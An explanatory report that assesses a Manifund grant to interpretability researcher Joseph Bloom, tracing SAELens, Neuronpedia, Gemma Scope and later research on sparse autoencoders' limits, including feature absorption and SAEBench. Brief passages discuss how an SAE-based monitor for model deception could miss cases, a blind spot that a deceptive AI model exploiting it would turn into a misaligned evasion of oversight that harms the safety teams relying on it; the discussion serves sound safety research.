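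Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. To address this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, extended SAELens to generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features packed into 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some can appear only when a more general one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Researchers can train an SAE on this data in 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end processor and compare its dictionary with the known features. None of the SAE types tested in the paper recovered the features perfectly.

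### How many people use it

SAELens downloads have grown rapidly. Around June 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed 2,577 downloads of *sae-lens* in the previous month. By April 2025, it listed 16,800 a month. On 1 May 2026, another tracker, DepScope, listed 18,241 a week, or about 79,000 a month.

These figures do not measure how many people use SAELens, because one researcher may download the package many times and automated systems download it too. According to PyPI Stats, some organisations keep complete copies of the package index, which produces extra downloads whenever a new version appears. SAELens had 132 versions in April 2025 and 239 a year later, so its frequent releases probably account for some of the growth.

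Other signs of activity are harder to inflate by accident. The project had 53 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, around June 2024. By December 2024 it had 484 stars and 50 contributors, according to Snyk's *sae-lens* page. SourcePulse's *SAELens* page listed 1,220 stars in about February 2026, along with 22 proposed code changes in 30 days. These numbers are high for a specialised research tool, and the proposed changes show that people were still working on it two years after Bloom's release.

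SAELens had a rival package, dictionary-learning, which had just 194 downloads a month in April 2025. However, it had been on the package index for only two months, and many researchers probably took the code directly from GitHub. The two projects overlapped in *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs. Bloom, Tigges and Lin helped build its infrastructure, and Chanin contributed one of the tests, but its lead researchers adapted their training code from dictionary-learning.

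Recent research still uses SAELens's additions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports training 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, covering five types at seven levels of sparsity. The researchers also included deliberately broken SAEs and a perfect one to see whether common tests could tell them apart.

### Neuronpedia and Gemma Scope

An SAE's features have numbers instead of names, so people usually inspect them with a dashboard, a page that shows the passages where a feature fires most strongly, how often it fires and which words it makes more likely. Bloom generated his first dashboards with code by Callum McDougall, who had reproduced a design from Anthropic. Users had to download the dashboards in bulk.

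Lin, a former Apple engineer, had started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game in which players explained individual neurons in GPT-2 Small. Austin Chen of Manifund gave him $2,500 that year, mainly because the site was well made. Chen was much less sure it would be useful for AI safety.

Soon after Bloom's release, Lin commented on the post that he had already put the first 3,000 or so features from each layer on Neuronpedia. Together they then uploaded the full set, which produced about 295,000 dashboards. Bloom's features gave the site a new purpose, and Lin dropped the game to build a tool for researchers. According to Lin's project page on Manifund, in early 2024 Lin did all the coding, design and operations, while Bloom tested the site, helped decide what to build next, introduced Lin to other researchers, and trained and uploaded new SAEs.

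Their largest early project was for Google DeepMind, which announced *Gemma Scope* on 31 July 2024. Gemma Scope was a collection of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. DeepMind's own team, which included Nanda and Conmy, designed and trained the SAEs. The training took about 15% as much compute as training the larger of the two models, far more than an independent researcher could afford.

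Gemma Scope used JumpReLU SAEs, a newer type that sets weak features to zero but leaves strong ones unchanged. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.5 would give (3, 0, 0) and reduce the squared error from 0.41 to 0.16.

DeepMind thanked Lin, Bloom and Tigges for their "assistance with the interactive demo", which Neuronpedia hosted. Bloom and Tigges also worked on the code that let SAELens users load the Gemma Scope SAEs. Bloom's contribution was to make the SAEs easier for others to explore and use. A 2026 Manifund fundraising post said he had used his grant to "partner with DeepMind on Gemma Scope", which could give the impression that he helped create the SAEs.

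Decode Research planned 40 million dashboards, each with an explanation written by a language model, and had finished about 20% when it asked on Manifund for help with the computing cost. Nanda wrote that he expected to fund at least part of this, but his public list of donations does not include a payment for it.

Neuronpedia has since grown well beyond Bloom's SAEs. By autumn 2026, visitors could search more than 50 million features and other vectors, including features from SAEs that Chanin had trained on the recent Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models. The site still hosted Bloom's 2024 set, along with several newer methods that do not use SAEs. Neuronpedia originally covered individual neurons, and in November 2026 it added 8.6 million of them from nine models.

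### Later grants for the tools

After Bloom's grant, two other small Manifund grants supported work on SAEs and SAELens. In 2024 Tom McGrath, a former DeepMind researcher, asked for $10,000 to pay for computing. His proposal, *Train great open-source sparse autoencoders*, described plans to compare training methods with Bloom and then train SAEs on GPT-2 Small and on models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The project raised $4,025, including $4,000 from Nanda.

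Nanda thought a careful comparison would be valuable because researchers were proposing many new methods and few people were checking them. He did not give the full amount, partly because his team at DeepMind was studying similar questions and hoped to release its own SAEs, as it did with Gemma Scope. He also disclosed that Bloom was still in his mentoring programme. A donor later asked on the project page what had become of the work, but the page shows no reply.

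In 2025 Nanda gave $6,800 for Chanin's work on SAELens and other Decode projects, the full amount Chanin had requested. Nanda had invited the application. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, he explained that Tigges, who had the main research background at Decode, had decided to leave, and that Chanin could complement Lin's engineering with research experience. Nanda's two grants totaled $10,800, about a fifth of what Bloom had raised in 2023.

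## Judging how the grant turned out

### What the funders concluded

Abramovitch gave the first assessment early on, in a comment on the project page. He wrote that Bloom had "been crushing it", had made good research progress, and sent his two main donors an update every month. He promised to make sure Bloom got more money if he needed it, and scored the grant "10/10".

Abramovitch's comment has no exact date, but he probably gave the score around the end of 2023. On Bloom's profile, a brief "Thanks Marcus!", which seems to be a reply to the score, comes just before the progress update, and the announcement of the GPT-2 Small SAEs comes after both. Bloom had not yet released the SAEs, and was about to write that his first phase had gone slowly and done little for the field. The score therefore shows that a donor was happy with a hard-working recipient who kept in touch and had the approval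 of experts. It cannot be a judgement of SAELens, which did not exist as a package until about April 2024.

Abramovitch soon used the grant as a guide when making others. He gave $4,800 to another alignment researcher partly because of Nanda's endorsement, which he said had "worked out fantastically" with Bloom. About two years later, he gave $24,110 to a project on isolating language models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He had spoken to the applicant for about 45 minutes and expected the grant to be similar to Bloom's. But one good result is weak evidence for a way of choosing people, and his other early grants varied widely.

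Bloom's $25,000 was the largest of Abramovitch's early grants. He had also given $15,000 to the project on steering AI models, which planned to use a brain–computer interface, though he could not assess the work. When he asked for news, at about the time he scored Bloom's grant, that project had not started. It needed more money to be viable, and his donation was still in the recipient's account, but he remained optimistic about her. He also gave $10,000 towards the first funding for Timaeus, a research group whose theory he said he was "not equipped to judge". Timaeus became the programme's biggest success. According to Manifund, it later merged with an organisation called Resolution and earned a $160 million grant.

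Manifund's view of the Bloom grant is favourable, but it has not always singled the grant out. Austin Chen, commenting on Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, called Bloom and Lin two of Manifund's standout grantees. *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson's 2025 review for Manifund, lists three favourite grants and three poorer fits, and Bloom's is in neither group. Richardson looked for early projects that needed money quickly, that larger funders might miss, and that a regrantor was unusually well placed to spot. Bloom's grant met the first condition better than the other two, because he already had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and Nanda had recommended him in a pool that many funders could see.

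In 2026 Manifund listed Bloom's and Lin's grants together as the third of six "top hits" in a fundraising post meant to show successes. Manifund's staff had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank past grants, and chose Claude's top five and its eighth. The post also credits six months of research to a $25,000 grant, but that was only Abramovitch's share of the $51,400, so the result looks about half as expensive as it was.

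In a follow-up post, Manifund suggests Bloom as a possible regrantor and notes that he now leads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. That is a good outcome in itself for donors who gave mainly because they had confidence in him.

### What the money paid for

Manifund's post says Bloom used the funding to release SAELens and partner with DeepMind on Gemma Scope. The dates support only part of this.

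| Date | Bloom's support | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund, $50,000 | Decision-transformer research, published from early 2023 |
| July 2023 | Manifund, eventually $51,400 | MemoryDT research with Bailey |
| October–November 2023 | Manifund | MemoryDT post, spelling post, switch to SAEs |
| Winter 2023–24 | Manifund, with supervision through MATS | SAE training library |
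| By January 2024 | Lightspeed Grants agrees to six more months | Library in use on several models |
| 2 February 2024 | Probably still Manifund | Twelve GPT-2 Small SAEs and their training code |
| About April 2024 | Manifund or Lightspeed | First packaged version of SAELens |
| 31 July 2024 | Probably Lightspeed or Decode Research | Gemma Scope |

The exact date the Manifund money ran out is unclear. In his progress update, Bloom described the MemoryDT work, which he published in October, as the first three months of the grant. That implies a start in about July 2023, so six months of support would have ended in about January 2024. But he also wrote of the grant's end as still to come, and expected six months of Lightspeed money to carry him through most of 2024. This makes more sense if the Manifund period began in about October and ended in the spring. He may have lived on what remained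 of his earlier grant that summer.

On either reading, the Manifund grant supported Bloom while he wrote the training library, and he released the SAEs within the grant period or just after it. The packaged library came out near the end of that period at the earliest. Gemma Scope followed months later, and DeepMind trained those SAEs itself. The grant arguably paid for the code that grew into SAELens.

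A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it, which can be much less than everything the grant paid for.

Without the Manifund grant, Bloom might have found money elsewhere. Lightspeed was willing to support him for six months, and he might have spent that money first. It could have covered the switch to SAEs and the February release, but he would then have run short later in 2024, when he and others were turning his code into a proper package. He might also have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund again. During MATS he turned down the programme's own funding and travel money, so for those months the Manifund grant partly saved MATS an expense. But when he raised the Manifund money in mid-2023, he had no guarantee of a Lightspeed grant or a place at MATS, and without an income he could have taken a job that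 left no time for either.

Chanin, Tigges, Duong and Lin also did much of the work that made the library useful, and the 2023 grant paid none of them. A rival package, dictionary-learning, was also available, and *SAEBench* used it to train more than 200 SAEs. If Bloom had done something else, researchers could still have trained SAEs, but they would probably have had fewer ready-made ones and less agreement on a common format.

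The grant most likely made good public SAEs, and convenient tools for using them, available some months sooner. Richardson similarly estimates that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway but started months earlier because of Manifund. A few months mattered for SAEs because interest in the method was rising quickly and Neuronpedia was ready to host the Gemma Scope demonstration by July 2024.

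The funding that followed is a limited measure of the grant's success, because it mostly reflects other funders' confidence and was for a team, not just Bloom. *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a 2024 funding proposal by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, puts later funding for projects associated with Bloom through Decode Research and Neuronpedia at more than $500,000, about ten times the Manifund grant. Manifund uses this kind of comparison to argue that its $143,000 for Timaeus would now be worth $7.6 million if treated as shares in a startup. Whether any of the money did good depends on whether SAEs are useful.

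### What researchers learned about SAEs

In his update, Bloom asked whether SAEs capture all the information they should and whether they systematically misrepresent any of it. Much of the best evidence on both questions comes from research he took part in, and it is unfavorable to SAEs.

Bloom supervised Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues on *A is for Absorption* (2024), which returned to the problem of first letters. They trained linear probes to detect a word's first letter from Gemma 2 2B's activations, then looked for SAE features that did the same. Many features seemed to, but no SAE in the Gemma Scope collection matched the probes overall.

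For example, one feature fired on words beginning with S and had an F1 score of 0.81, so most people looking at its dashboard would think they understood it. Yet it did not fire on "short". The SAE had a separate feature for that word, which represented the first letter instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe for S as the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. The effect disappeared if the researchers first removed the part of the feature pointing towards "starts with S".

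Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It follows from the penalty that makes SAEs sparse. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. An SAE could represent them in two ways:

- two separate features, each at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ
- one combined feature at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ

Both rebuild the activation exactly, so training favours the combined feature. The "starts with S" feature can then stay inactive on "short", and anyone relying on it gets a wrong answer without warning. This can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

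The researchers used SAELens to confirm the cause with artificial data. They created four known features and trained an SAE with room for only four. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When the researchers made one feature appear only alongside another, the SAE's version of the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

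They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not solve it. The researchers measured only first letters, tested few SAEs of types other than Gemma Scope's, and could not apply their measure to the later layers. They think they probably underestimated the problem. If an SAE feature for deception had the same kind of gap, a safety team monitoring it could miss the cases that mattered.

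*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which Bloom and Tigges co-wrote, tested some researchers' more ambitious suggestion that SAEs might find a single, complete list of a model's basic concepts. One method, stitching, transfers features between SAEs of different sizes, and it showed that SAEs were missing some features. The other trains a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. Features from a large SAE often turned out to be combinations of features from a smaller one. In an example Chanin and colleagues cite from related work, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

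An SAE's size therefore affects which concepts it finds, as well as how many. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for basic units in another way or choose the size that suits their task. Choosing by task is reasonable for someone exploring a model, but it is a poor substitute for finding the concepts the model itself uses, which was Bloom's goal in early 2024.

### Do they help with practical tasks?

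*SAEBench* compared seven types of SAE on eight measures. In one test, the aim is to change a model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer about the language spoken there stays French. This should be possible if the SAE stores the two facts separately. Another test uses a classifier that is meant to recognise professions but also relies on gender. If the SAE has isolated gender, removing a few of its features should make the classifier more accurate.

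SAEs that reconstructed activations well often did no better on such tests. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than several other types but led on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. The basic type that Bloom had released in 2024 trailed other types on five of the measures. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made individual features easier to interpret, but for most types they made concepts harder to separate. Bloom had judged his 2024 SAEs largely by reconstruction and sparsity, so his figures were weaker evidence of usefulness than they appeared at the time.

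Simpler methods also beat SAEs on several of the tasks. But when a classifier could use only one number to recognise a concept, it did considerably better with an SAE feature than with a single raw number from the residual stream. SAEs do gather information about a concept into fewer places. However, researchers who have labelled examples do not need to limit themselves to one number, because they can train a probe on the whole activation.

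In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. As a result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority, less than a year and a half after Nanda had supported Bloom's move into the field.

Another grant recipient, whose project Nanda had also helped to fund, got a similar result. Manifund's *Understanding SAE features using sparse feature circuits* reports that SAE features represented concepts accurately on familiar data but often failed on data of a different kind. No feature reliably carried over to all the new data better than a probe.

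Defenders of SAEs mostly reply that such tests measure the wrong thing. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* argues that SAEs can find concepts nobody had listed, whereas a probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for. Tests on known concepts, such as harmful intent, don't measure that ability. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov defended another use in 2025, arguing that SAEs are good for steering a model's behaviour if researchers select the right features.

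The argument about discovery is good, but it supports a much narrower claim. A feature that suggests an idea can be useful even if it misses some cases, because researchers can check the idea by other means. But they cannot treat the feature's failure to activate as evidence that a model is not deceiving anyone. Bloom took a similar view in a 2024 comment on Clarke and colleagues' proposal. He compared SAEs to a microscope that researchers were still perfecting, and said researchers could not always tell real structure from scratches on the lens.

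In 2026 researchers were still arguing about the basics of SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether SAEs beat random baselines, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) reports hidden multiple meanings and redundancy in what SAEs learn. Other researchers were still training SAEs on new models and publishing them on Neuronpedia. SAEs had become a common tool for exploration, but their faults were well documented and there was little support for using them as a dependable safety check.

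### A useful tool for a disputed method

SAELens can be valuable even if SAEs never do what people in 2024 hoped they would. Researchers used it to show what causes absorption, and Clarke and colleagues used SAEs that Bloom had trained on GPT-2 Small to study whether some features make sense only in groups. Shared tools made it easier for researchers, including those sceptical of the method, to find its faults and try out repairs. Without these tools, each group would have had to work out whether a bad result came from SAEs in general or from a mistake in its own code, as Bloom's early users did.

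One drawback of a convenient library is that it can draw researchers to a method because it is easy to use, and some of SAELens's users might have done more good with probes or another method. Download figures do not show whether this happened, since they rise whether people are making discoveries or finding that their ideas do not work.

In 2025, Nanda's team moved away from research on SAEs, but he paid for Chanin to work on SAELens that same year. He wrote on Manifund that Decode Research played a valuable role in providing infrastructure for interpretability researchers, and that he had really liked some of Chanin's earlier research, "like the feature absorption paper".
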